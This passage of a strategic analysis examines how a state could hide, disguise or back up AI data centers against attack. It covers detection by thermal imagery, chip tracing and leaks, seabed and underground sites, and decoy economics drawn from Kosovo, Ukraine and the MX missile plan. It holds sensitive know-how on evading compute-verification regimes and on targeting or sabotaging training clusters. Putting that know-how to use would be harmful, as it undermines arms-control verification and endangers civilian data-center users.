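Thermal images have so far been more useful for checking known sites than for finding hidden ones. Epoch AI sometimes uses drones with thermal cameras to learn whether a data center has started running, but a rival can't easily fly drones over China. Korean researchers used satellite images to trace warm water from the 5,900 MW Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but they already knew where it entered the sea. Landsat-8's thermal images have a resolution of 100 metres per pixel, which is too coarse to distinguish the coolers of neighbouring buildings. HotSat-2,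 a newer commercial satellite, takes thermal images at 3.5 metres per pixel by day and night, which should be enough to show whether a large cooling plant is running.

#### Chips and paperwork

Chip sales records show a chip's owner more often than its location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and another 1.1 million to China as a whole. They expect further tracing to leave around a million chips worldwide with no known owner, which sets a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

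Smuggling makes chips much harder to trace in China. Epoch AI estimates that indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, less than half of its central estimate for all smuggling. Chips that Huawei makes and sells in China also leave no customs records abroad.

Local officials can reveal a data center's location before it has any chips. The Tom's Hardware article *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* summarizes a Bloomberg report on projects that authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved. About 70% of the computing was to go into a single state-owned site in Yiwu County. The approvals don't prove that the chips arrived, but an intelligence service could learn from them which county to watch.

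#### Staff

The more people know about a site, the more likely it is that one of them talks. Suppose each person who knows its location has a 1 in 5,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. With 100 such people, the chance of a leak is about 2% a year and 10% over five years. Builders and suppliers can easily bring the number to 2,000, which raises the chance to 33% a year and 86% over five years.

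The chance that any one person leaks a data center's location is unknown and depends on how the state treats its staff. But even the Manhattan Project, which kept whole towns off public maps, had Soviet informants among its scientists.

### Four places to hide

#### Ordinary industrial buildings

The simplest way to hide a data center is to disguise it as a factory or warehouse. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, note that equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments, and that staff movements and construction attract little attention. They think such a site may be easier to detect than an underwater one once it is running, but they did not test this.

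Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether detection is technically possible, and their threshold applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. They cannot rule out that an owner who tries could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain. A hidden building with 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold more compute than Horinger does now.

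The original Colossus shows that a data center's building is easier to hide than its power and cooling equipment. xAI put it in a disused appliance factory, which would have been good cover, though the company was not trying to hide it. Three substations, rows of chillers and cooling towers, and gas turbines now surround the factory.

#### Mines and tunnels

Teague and colleagues also consider a mine or a new tunnel a better hiding place than the seabed, because technicians can reach the servers and a state can pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. They assume the site would have its own power supply. Their brief comparison doesn't examine a particular design or how the site would get rid of its heat.

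Heat probably limits buried data centers to modest sizes, because a large one needs the sea, a big river or a field of cooling towers to cool it, and analysts can look for all of these. Instruments near a suspected site can also detect the vibration of pumps and compressors through the rock. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country, and say that damping could defeat it.

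Fordow, which the American government knew about before it opened, is a warning for anyone relying on a mountain for secrecy.

#### The seabed

Teague and colleagues studied a much larger site, with 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 MW. They assumed 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each, about 35 metres underwater and spread over 2 to 9 hectares, with cables to the shore. Nobody has independently verified a fully submerged pod that large. Microsoft tested a 240 kW cylinder off Orkney and dropped the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial underwater data centers, off Hainan and Shanghai, though the Shanghai one is only partly submerged.

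Power and cooling are manageable for a data center on the seabed, but repairs are a severe problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. On land, technicians can fix a faulty network link by replugging it or cleaning the fibre, but on the seabed the state would have to install many spare links and accept long delays.

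Finding the pods once they are running would also be hard. In calm, shallow water, 150 MW of heat would raise the temperature by roughly 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which a satellite might detect. Along most open coasts, currents would dilute the heat until it could not be distinguished from natural variation of about 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Transformers in the pods would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating microphone might detect them from 5 to 20 km away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the listener would probably still need sonar to identify the source.

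Installation and repair would be much more conspicuous. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables the site needs. Satellites can track these ships even when their transponders are off, and can watch the few shipyards able to build large pressure vessels. A state that finished a site before anyone was looking would avoid detection during construction, but maintenance ships would still have to return to the site.

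The study concludes that a wealthy state could put data centers on the seabed, at great cost and with long delays, but that using industrial buildings and mines would be much easier. A trailing power that fears sabotage has another reason to avoid the seabed. Saboteurs blew up the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, and the first official investigations did not name a culprit.

#### Many very small nodes

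A node of 16 H100s draws about 16 kW and has no signature that a satellite could recognise. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines whether a developer could secretly train a frontier model on such nodes, each too small to require registration under a proposed treaty. MIRI estimates that the developer would need tens of thousands of nodes and that technicians would have to visit every one. It concludes that the network would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

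That conclusion depends on the treaty. MIRI assumes that the member states have already located most AI chips, that informants get rewards and protection, and that the United States and China can inspect suspicious sites. In response to the study, MIRI also proposed a limit on each node's memory, which would multiply the number of nodes needed by five. A trailing power preparing for sabotage would face none of these measures on its own territory, so it could probably keep small nodes hidden for longer. The nodes would still waste much of their computing power on a large training run, as MIRI's efficiency model showed.

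| Hiding place | Size studied | Main weakness | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial building | 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment above 10 MW | Detectable above 10 MW if undisguised, otherwise uncertain |
| Mine or tunnel | No specific size | Excavated rock, heat | Easier to maintain than the seabed |
| Seabed | 100,000 H100-equivalents | Cable ships, repairs | Possible but unlikely |
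| Many small nodes | Up to 16 H100-equivalents each | Number of people involved | Highly unlikely to stay secret under a treaty |

Dispersing a training run across several hidden sites makes them easier to trace. In a single data center, the chips exchange their results on an internal network that outsiders can't see. Sites that train together send this traffic over cables between them, so anyone who finds one site can follow its cables to the others. Hidden sites are therefore better suited to work that each can do alone, such as small experiments or running finished models.

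### How much compute could stay hidden

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI development. For this scenario, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated with 80% confidence that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The central estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures, which a reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes, assume that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and that both governments act competently.

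The 1.5 million H100-equivalents are almost as much as all the compute inside China today, because the scenario is set in a future with far more chips. That figure is at most 1.4% of the total only if the world has more than 100 million H100-equivalents, about five times ChinaTalk's count of today's stock. The same percentages of today's stock come to roughly 20,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% to 17% of China's domestic compute.

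The group says so little could be hidden because most chips are in enormous data centers and many of the others can be traced through sales records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who worked on the scenario, says the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about the plan, say about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that governments could declare.

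These forecasts come from one group, which says its members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain. The estimate also covers only what China could hide with one year of preparation while American investigators trace chips. A state with several years to prepare and no treaty could probably hide more.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. A trailing power that fears sabotage would hide compute for a more modest purpose, to keep its existing models running and some research going until it could rebuild.

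### The military complex near Beijing

In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex southwest of Beijing, which American officials believed would be a wartime command center. Satellite images showed construction across about 1,500 acres (6 square kilometers), roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon, and signs of work underground.

An online essay, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that Beijing Military City could hide a data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It argues that the site is big enough, that a military purpose explains the heavy security, and that satellites can't see underground halls. The essay presents this only as a possibility.

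The data center is an inference from the complex's observed size, security and digging, which fit a command bunker at least as well. The essay's size comparison is also misleading. It sets the whole complex against a 92-acre Meta campus in Louisiana, but 92 acres matches the four million square feet of floor space that Meta announced, and the land around it covers more than 2,000 acres.

A 100 MW data center would need a large cooling plant or a river to carry the heat away, and a substation or power plant large enough to supply it. Until someone reports equipment on that scale, the complex is weak evidence that China is hiding AI compute.

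### What secrecy costs

Secrecy slows hiring and purchasing. A state has to vet every engineer, builder and supplier, and it can't advertise the work or bring in foreign specialists. It also has to buy equipment through fewer companies and without open tenders, which usually means higher prices and longer waits. The published detection studies do not measure these delays, so any figure is a guess. But if the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, a six-month delay cuts a new batch's share of that stock by more than a third when it starts running.

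Staff at a secret site also learn less from others. AI researchers routinely use code, papers and advice from outside their own organisation. A hidden team can read what others publish but can't easily ask questions or show its own work. Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's military head, wanted scientists to know only what their own task required, but Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on open discussion inside it because he thought the work would suffer without it.

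RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is about protecting models from theft rather than hiding buildings, but it gives some idea of what working in a secret data center would be like. The design it describes has limited outside connections, software that staff can't readily change and tight control over who enters. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These limits are tolerable for running a finished model, but researchers who change their code every day would find them much harder to work with.

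Finally, a state that wants to keep each site below the 10 MW threshold has to split its compute among many sites. Hiding a tenth of China's domestic compute (180,000 H100-equivalents) would take about 15 sites with Nvidia B200 chips, or 38 with chips like those at Horinger. Each site needs its own guards, technicians and cover story, and the state can't easily combine the sites for a large training run.

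The survival formula can be used to estimate how much compute secrecy would save. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 19% of the state's compute would survive an attack if the attacker knew every site. If the state hides a fifth of its compute, without making it any harder to hit or destroy, and the attacker finds none of the hidden sites, about 35% survives on average. If each hidden site instead has a 10% chance of being found every year, the attacker knows about 41% of them after five years and 65% after ten, and the share that survives falls to 29% and then 25%.

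In the earlier example, about 32% of the compute survived when a fifth of it was buried, or 24% if the attacker had bombs suited to buried targets. Secrecy and burial give similar protection on these assumptions, but secrecy protects less as the attacker discovers sites. To keep the benefit, the state would have to move chips out of sites it thinks the attacker has found, or keep building new ones.

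## Decoys, from Kosovo to Ukraine, and whether they would work for data centers

A state that can't keep its data centers secret can still try to make an attacker unsure which buildings matter. The wars in Kosovo and Ukraine suggest that cheap fakes can draw expensive weapons, mostly when the real target can move and the attacker sees it only briefly. A data center can't move, and an attacker can watch it for years. Hiding the most important chips among many working data centers is therefore more promising than building empty decoys.

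### Why a decoy works

Decoys waste an attacker's weapons and time. If an army puts out three fake rocket launchers for every real one and the enemy can't tell them apart, three out of four missiles hit fakes on average. Analysts also need longer to study each target, and the real launcher may drive away in the meantime. After the strike, the attacker doesn't know how much it destroyed, which matters a great deal if its plan depends on destroying nearly everything.

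A decoy needs to fool only the sensors the attacker uses, and only for as long as the attacker watches. An aircraft painted on concrete may fool a camera directly overhead, but it has no height and casts no shadow, so radar or a photograph taken at an angle exposes it. A rubber tank needs a heater to fool a thermal camera. The longer the attacker watches, the more the owner has to imitate, because real equipment needs fuel and crews, and vehicles leave tracks around it.

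### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to force its troops out of Kosovo. The Yugoslav army hid tanks between buildings, stopped travelling in the open and set out decoys. An American pilot who flew strikes there recalls in an article for NDU Press (2019) that decoys became more common as the war went on. Estimates of what the bombing hit differ enormously:

| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
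|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

NATO's September figures came from a team of about 200 people who checked the pilots' reports one by one. Pilots had claimed hits in 1,955 of roughly 3,000 missions, according to CBS News. The team accepted only the claims supported by a second source, such as cockpit video, a satellite image or a wreck, which was about half of them. For the 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, The Independent reported that investigators found 26 wrecks and confirmed another 67 hits from other sources. Of the rest, 19 were duplicates, 9 had hit decoys and 60 could not be confirmed.

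Newsweek based its much lower figures on an Air Force report that it said officials had suppressed. According to The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo*, investigators had searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter and found evidence for only 58 of the 744 strikes NATO had called confirmed. Rebecca Grant, who had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) that Newsweek had a working draft covering only the search for wrecks. The searchers began in early July, after the Yugoslav army had left with about a hundred heavy transporters that could carry damaged tanks. All 26 vehicles they found were beyond repair, so the army had no reason to take them home.

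NATO and Newsweek may both have reported honestly, because NATO counted hits and Newsweek counted wrecks. The number of vehicles destroyed was probably between the two. A hundred transporters could have removed 67 damaged vehicles in the ten days the withdrawal took, but nobody has shown that they did. Grant trusts NATO's count mainly because every hit had two sources, but that doesn't rule out decoys, since a video and a satellite image could both show the same plywood tank.

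Decoys explain little of the fall from 120 tanks to 93. The investigators identified only 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, or about 2%. This is a minimum, since they would have counted any decoy that fooled them as a tank. Hiding probably protected the army more than decoys did. By the end of April, more than five weeks into the campaign, NATO had validated hits on only 11 tanks. Pilots scored far more hits from the middle of May, when the weather improved and more aircraft were available.

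### Ukraine

In 2022 the United States gave Ukraine a small number of HIMARS, truck-mounted rocket launchers that soon became a priority target for Russia. Ukraine built wooden copies. Russian drones spotted them and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea armed with cruise missiles, the Washington Post reported in August 2022. An unnamed Ukrainian official told the Post that the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr missiles within a few weeks. Outside estimates put the price of a Kalibr at about $1 million or more, so if the official was right, Russia wasted about $10 million or more.

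Since then both sides have bought decoys in bulk. Britain sends Ukraine flat-pack copies of the vehicles it donates, up to 30 for each real one, and some come with heaters. Euromaidan Press (2025) quotes a British officer as saying that they look real from 25 metres. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* reports that Russia imports inflatable aircraft, tanks and missile launchers from China, and that some of the aircraft cost only several hundred dollars. Chinese manufacturers advertise models that imitate the heat and radar signals of real equipment. Outsiders don't know how much Russia has spent on them, because the customs category also includes camping gear.

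The Patriot, an American air defence system that Ukraine needs against ballistic missiles, is the most instructive case. *False Targets, Real Survivability*, a Modern War Institute article by two American officers, explains that Ukrainian crews build copies from painted wood, metal and broken parts. A team stays near each copy, moves the fake radar and launchers around, and tends to the wreckage after a strike as if it were real. Real Patriot crews rarely switch on their radars, so a silent fake doesn't stand out. Russia claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and up to five more later that year, but Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and still had working ones.

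The officers see these claims as evidence that the decoys work. They are probably right, but Russia may also have exaggerated, or counted a single damaged launcher as a whole system.

#### What drones and satellites have changed

Armies now watch each other more often because they have more drones. But electronic jamming and air defences have pushed both sides toward cheap reconnaissance drones that send low-resolution video, so a rough decoy is good enough. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *Rusia trimite tancuri gonflabile pe front*, a Romanian news report, that decoys have become more important because constant observation makes large equipment so hard to hide.

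The weapons that decoys draw have also become cheaper. A $500 inflatable that draws a $1 million missile costs the attacker far more than the defender, but if it draws a small attack drone that also costs about $500, both sides lose about the same amount. The decoy still saves the real vehicle for the moment.

In January 2026 a Russian drone destroyed a fake F-16 at an airfield about 200 km behind the front. The drone's video showed that the wings sagged and the air intake was the wrong shape, and the Russian unit admitted it had hit a copy, according to Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje*. The strike still used up the drone. Trench Art's *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026) argues that Ukraine will need more of these decoys as Russian drones fly deeper.

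Decoys have done worse at fixed bases. In September 2023 satellite images showed outlines of Tu-95 bombers painted on the parking areas at Engels, a Russian air base (TWZ's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron*). Similar paintings later appeared at an airfield in Crimea and at least 12 other bases. British military intelligence noted that Russian helicopters kept landing on the painted jets, which gave them away (Forces News' *Russian forces' mistakes repeatedly give away their own fake decoy aircrafts*). The airpower analyst Justin Bronk thinks the paintings were meant to fool drones with simple image recognition rather than human analysts (RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields*).

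It is unknown whether the paint ever diverted a drone, but it did not keep the bases safe. *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In "Greatest Hits" Video* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Ukraine's security service claims to have hit at least 15 parked aircraft in 2025. Hardened shelters protect aircraft even when the attacker knows their exact location, and satellite images from October 2026 show such shelters at Millerovo and Kursk, where jets had stood in the open five years earlier (RFE/RL's *The Coverup*).

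Russia has more recently placed mannequins and mock machine guns beside roads in occupied Ukraine, probably to distract drones that choose targets with machine vision. There is no reliable evidence on whether this works, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*.

### The MX missile and its 4,600 shelters

In the late 1970s, American planners worried that accurate Soviet warheads could destroy the country's land-based nuclear missiles in their silos. President Jimmy Carter approved a plan to build some 4,600 concrete shelters in the Southwestern desert and hide 200 new MX missiles among them (Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*). Each missile would have 23 shelters, and large trucks would secretly move it between them. The Soviet Union would know where every shelter was but not which ones held missiles.

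An MX carried ten warheads. Without the shelters, a Soviet planner could aim two warheads at each of the 200 missiles. If each had an 85% chance of destroying its target, 400 warheads would leave only four or five missiles. With the shelters, the same planner has to attack all 4,600. The Soviet Union's largest missiles, the SS-18s, could deliver 3,080 warheads under the limits of SALT II, an arms control treaty that the two countries signed in 1979. If each warhead hit a different shelter, the share of missiles that survived would be:

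1 − 0.85 × 3,080 / 4,600 = 43%

The United States would keep about 86 missiles with 860 warheads, and the Soviet Union would have used up its whole SS-18 force.

The scheme therefore depended on the Soviet Union not learning which shelters held missiles. A loaded shelter could differ from an empty one in weight, heat, magnetism or radio noise, so the Air Force planned to put dummy loads in the empty ones and have the trucks behave the same way at every stop, an effort it called "preservation of location uncertainty". If Soviet intelligence had found a way to rule out half of the empty shelters, the 3,080 warheads would have been more than enough to target the remaining 2,400, and only about 23 missiles would have survived.

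Secrecy also had to be compatible with arms control. The Soviet Union was entitled to count American missiles, so designers added ports to the shelters through which satellites could check that most of them were empty. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, thought these ports unnecessary. Its report to Congress, *The MX Weapon System*, also said that nobody could yet predict how many shelters the system would need or what it would cost, and that keeping the missiles' locations secret might restrict public access to the land.

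The number of shelters needed was unpredictable because the Soviet Union could respond by building more warheads. With 9,200 warheads it could have hit every shelter twice and left only four or five missiles intact. GAO concluded that without limits on Soviet warheads, the system might need more shelters, a missile defence system or both. The US Senate never ratified SALT II. Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 with doubts about the plan, appointed a panel to review it and dropped the shelters that October. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing silos.

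### Why an empty data center makes a poor decoy

A false data center would have to deceive an attacker for years. Satellites can photograph the site from the day the ground is cleared, often enough to follow the work week by week. The Moscow Times' *Russia Builds Major New Drone Attack Base in 6 Weeks* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis that tracked one Russian base this way. A large data center takes much longer to build than that base. Once it is running, its power use and waste heat should show up in records or thermal images.

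An empty building with fake fans on the roof would probably fail as a decoy within months. A convincing one would have to be a working data center without the chips, with a substation, coolers that give off heat, and trucks and staff coming and going. The owner could supply the heat with load banks, large electric heaters that engineers use to test a data center's power and cooling before the servers arrive.

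A false hall of this kind is expensive. A 10 MW building would cost $115 million at the $11.5 million per megawatt of the Israeli surface data center described earlier. Running 10 MW of heaters for five years at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour would add $26 million, for a total of about $141 million. A real hall with its chips would cost about $300 million at Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt. MX shelters were much better suited to deception because an empty one needed only concrete and a dummy load.

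A state with surplus data centers may already own buildings it could use as decoys. Many of China's inland data centers are partly empty, so China would pay mainly for electricity and for heaters to imitate working servers. It would have to start running the heaters long before a crisis, because a hall that warmed up only when the crisis began would look suspicious.

### Hiding the critical chips among working data centers

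The cheaper approach is to put the critical chips in a few data centers among many that all do real work. The attacker then knows where all the buildings are but not which ones hold those chips.

A state could hide AI sites of about 10 MW among many ordinary data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount because it misses company-owned and Chinese sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about 500 from the same research. At 1 MW there are many more data centers to hide among, between 1,325 and 30,000, but the state would have to split its chips among ten times as many sites.

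#### Fifteen real halls among a hundred

Let *k* be the number of halls that hold critical chips and *N* the number of halls that look alike. The attacker can strike *A* of them once each, and a strike destroys its target with probability *q*. If the attacker has to choose at random and *A* is no larger than *N*, the share of critical halls that survive on average is:

share surviving = 1 − q × A / N

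The number of critical halls, *k*, determines how much compute is at stake and how many false halls the state needs, although it does not appear in the formula.

Suppose a state wants to protect 180,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of China's domestic compute. With Nvidia B200 chips, that much compute fits in 15 halls of 10 MW each. The attacker has enough weapons for 30 strikes, each with an 81% chance of destroying a surface hall. If there are no decoys, it strikes each hall twice.

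The table compares two ways to provide the others. The state can build false halls with heaters for $141 million each, or use existing commercial data centers as cover, which requires making the halls look alike from outside. The estimate includes $10 million per commercial hall for matching coolers and $5 million for 20 extra guards over five years, because posting guards at only the critical halls would reveal which ones they are.

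| False or ordinary halls | All halls (N) | Critical halls that survive | Cost if purpose-built | Cost if already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 4% | – | – |
| 15 | 30 | 19% | $2.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 45 | 60 | 60% | $6.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 85 | 100 | 76% | $12.0 billion | $1.3 billion |

Purpose-built decoy halls are a bad investment. Eighty-five of them would cost more than two and a half times as much as the 15 real halls and their chips, and would use 850 MW of power just to produce heat. Existing data centers would give the same protection for about a ninth of the price, because their owners have already paid for the buildings and earn money from them.

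The first few decoy halls add little protection because the attacker has spare weapons. Adding 15 raises the surviving share by only 15 percentage points, while the next 30 raise it by about 40. A state that can build only a few should probably spend the money on something else.

Burying the 15 halls instead would cost an extra $0.5–0.7 billion, at the earlier estimate of $3.5–4.6 million per megawatt. If the attacker strikes each hall twice and each strike has a 90% chance of hitting, about 67% of the halls survive if a hit has a 20% chance of destroying the chips, and about 21% if that chance is 60%. Hiding the halls among 45 commercial ones costs about the same and saves 60% of them, but unlike burial, it works only as long as the secret holds.

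#### How a small clue undoes it

An attacker without a list of the critical halls can still target them using any clue that is right more often than chance. Suppose American intelligence finds a sign, such as deliveries from a particular freight company, that fits 90% of the critical halls and 20% of the others. About 30 of the 100 halls would then look suspicious, and 13 or 14 of those would be critical. Thirty strikes could cover nearly all of the suspicious halls, and the share of critical halls that survive would drop from 76% to about 28%.

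AI halls are likely to produce such clues. Their racks are denser and more often liquid-cooled, their chips come through a few suppliers, and the engineers who maintain them have worked for well-known AI companies. The state can remove some of these differences by sending similar crates and crews to every hall, but each imitation costs money and increases the number of people who know the secret.

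The network traffic between halls training a model together is easier to disguise. The state can keep the links between all 100 halls constantly busy with encrypted, mostly random traffic, so that real exchanges don't stand out. With low-communication training, ten sites need only about 14 Gbps between neighbours, even for a trillion-parameter model, so ordinary leased lines could carry this constant traffic.

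Moving the chips occasionally would make the attacker's information outdated, as moving the missiles would have done in the MX plan. The servers for 12,000 H100s weigh about 200 tonnes, roughly a dozen truckloads. But chips, unlike missiles, can't be used while they are on a truck. If each move stops a hall for six weeks, moving every critical hall once a year would reduce their computing by about 12%.

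#### Attackers who don't have to choose

The scheme fails against an attacker with enough weapons to hit every hall. Attack drones like those Russia launches at Ukrainian cities cost roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each. Sending ten at each of 100 halls would cost $20–50 million, a small fraction of what the state spent on disguise. Cheap drones may not be able to reach data centers deep inside China, and ten may not destroy a hall. But as with the MX, the number of lookalikes has to grow with the attacker's stock of weapons.

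Hackers don't have to choose which buildings to attack, because once they have infected the software that manages the critical chips, they can disable the chips without knowing where they are. An attacker could also bribe an engineer at one data hall, who may know where the others are.

Using commercial data centers as cover also endangers their customers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian state media justified the strike on Amazon's Bahrain site by saying the site supported American military and intelligence operations. If a rival believes some of a country's ordinary data centers hold strategic compute, it may treat them all as targets, including those that store hospital records and process bank payments.

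### Decoys for shafts and transformers

Decoys may work better for the equipment around a data center than for the building itself. Against drones that steer by simple image recognition, a dummy transformer or cooler has to look right for only a few seconds, which Bronk suggests is also how Russia's painted jets work. A plywood or inflatable dummy might cost a few thousand dollars, while a large transformer costs millions. Dummies don't help against a missile sent to coordinates that an analyst chose from satellite images a month earlier. Concrete shelters like those around Ukraine's transformers protect against both drones and missiles, unless the weapon is too heavy for the shelter to withstand.

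False ventilation shafts could be more valuable at a buried site. At Fordow, the United States assigned six bombs to each of two shafts. If Iran had added ten convincing false ones, the same plan would have needed 72 bombs, nearly twice what the entire B-2 fleet can carry at once. A false shaft needs to be only a few metres deep, but it should have the same concrete collar as a real one and give off warm air.

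The builders would have to make the false shafts at the same time as the real ones. Analysts who follow the digging as closely as the Americans did at Fordow would probably notice a shaft that appeared later with no matching pile of rock.

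## Backup copies, spare hardware and isolated networks

Decoys and secret sites stop helping once an attacker learns the truth about them. A state can still limit the damage by keeping copies of its weights, code and data, though it can't copy chips or much of its staff's know-how. Each copy of the weights is also another thing to steal, a risk that spare electrical transformers don't carry.

### What fits in a vault

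A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte (TB) at 8 bits per parameter. A training checkpoint, which also contains the optimizer state, comes to 12 TB at full precision. The table assumes that disks cost $20 per terabyte. The sizes for code and experiment records are guesses.

| Item | Size | Disks for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 1 TB | $20 |
| Code and documents | 1 TB | $20 |
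| Training data | 100 TB | $2,000 |
| Weekly checkpoints for six months | 312 TB | $6,240 |
| Experiment records | 1,000 TB | $20,000 |

The whole set costs less than $30,000, about a millionth of the price of a gigawatt campus.

The code may be worth more than its size suggests, because it contains the methods that make training efficient. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). Going back to year-old methods would therefore set a state back about as much as losing two-thirds of its chips. But much of this know-how is in conversations and people's memories, so a disk saves only part of it. To back up the rest, a state has to teach several people the same job and keep them in different places.

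### A fire in South Korea

On 26 September 2025, workers at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon moved lithium-ion batteries without properly cutting the power, and a fire broke out. The fire took 709 government systems offline, according to Segye Ilbo's *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구*. An earlier count put the number at 647, of which the fire destroyed 96 and staff shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat (BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*).

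Of the 96 destroyed systems, 95 had a backup of their data. None had a standby server (Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, 2025), so officials had the data but no servers to run the systems on. They first expected recovery to take two weeks, then at least four, because they had to set up the destroyed systems again at another center in Daegu (Sakshi Post's *91 online govt services restored after data centre fire in S. Korea*). By mid-November, seven weeks after the fire, 652 of the 709 systems were working. The last came back on 30 December, after 95 days.

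Only G-Drive, where civil servants kept their working files, had no backup, and the fire erased all 858 TB of it. Officials said that its large, slow storage system did not allow an outside backup, according to Jeong (2025), in *NIRS fire destroys government's cloud storage system, no backups available*. Jeong reports that the loss affected 750,000 civil servants, while Asia Business Daily gives 191,000. At $20 per terabyte, the disks for a copy would have cost about $17,000, and a 10 Gbps link could have carried the data in eight days if the old system could have read it out that fast. An AI program is most likely to lose its experiment records this way, because they are bulky and runs can continue without them.

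South Korea is now spending about 94 billion won on copying data to other sites and about 250 billion won on running services at two centers at once, so that either can take over (ZDNet Korea's *3000억 DR 시장 열린다"…정부, KT·삼성SDS·NHN '3축' 앞세워 개편 나서나* (2026)). The government wants to restore its 76 most important systems within an hour of a disaster, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. Duplicate servers are affordable for a population register, but a duplicate AI campus costs as much as the original. An AI program can instead run its most urgent work at two sites and give both sites other work that can stop in an emergency.

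### What Ukraine sent abroad

Ukrainian law used to require some official data to stay on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law one week before Russia's invasion in February 2022, according to Babel's *Amazon helped Ukraine bring 10 million gigabytes of data*. On the day of the invasion, an Amazon manager and Ukraine's ambassador in London listed the most essential records, beginning with the population register, land ownership and taxes (Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022)). Amazon flew rugged storage units to Poland, and Ukrainians took them across the border. The units were in Kyiv on the third day of the war, and by summer the government, universities and companies had moved more than 10,000 TB to Amazon's data centers.

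On 1 March 2022 a Russian missile hit the center in Kyiv that held backup copies of the state registers. *The creation of a cyber security infrastructure* (President of Ukraine, 2022), an official account of a talk to American business leaders, credits Amazon's help with keeping every basic register running. This probably overstates Amazon's role. Services most likely kept running on the original servers, since the missile hit only the backups and the storage units had arrived just three days earlier. The copies abroad mattered because Ukraine could still have recovered if a later missile had hit the original servers too.

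A trailing AI power has far less to move than Ukraine did. The weights and code of its best models fit in a suitcase, and it could keep an encrypted copy in an embassy safe without relying on a foreign cloud company. It can also decide what is essential to copy and arrange the legal permissions before a crisis begins.

### Air gaps and how they fail

An air gap is supposed to keep hackers from causing damage that operators would have to repair from backups. Nobody can log in to an isolated training network from abroad, and malware already inside can't receive new commands.

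The best-known attack to cross an air gap is Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel built it to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. It probably got in on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop. It changed the centrifuges' speeds until some of them broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

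A training cluster takes in far more from outside than an enrichment plant does, including new code, data, software updates and spare parts. Any of these can be used to sabotage the cluster, as can the cables and cooling equipment that IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns about. A saboteur who copied Stuxnet's approach would introduce small errors into a training run while keeping the monitoring screens looking normal.

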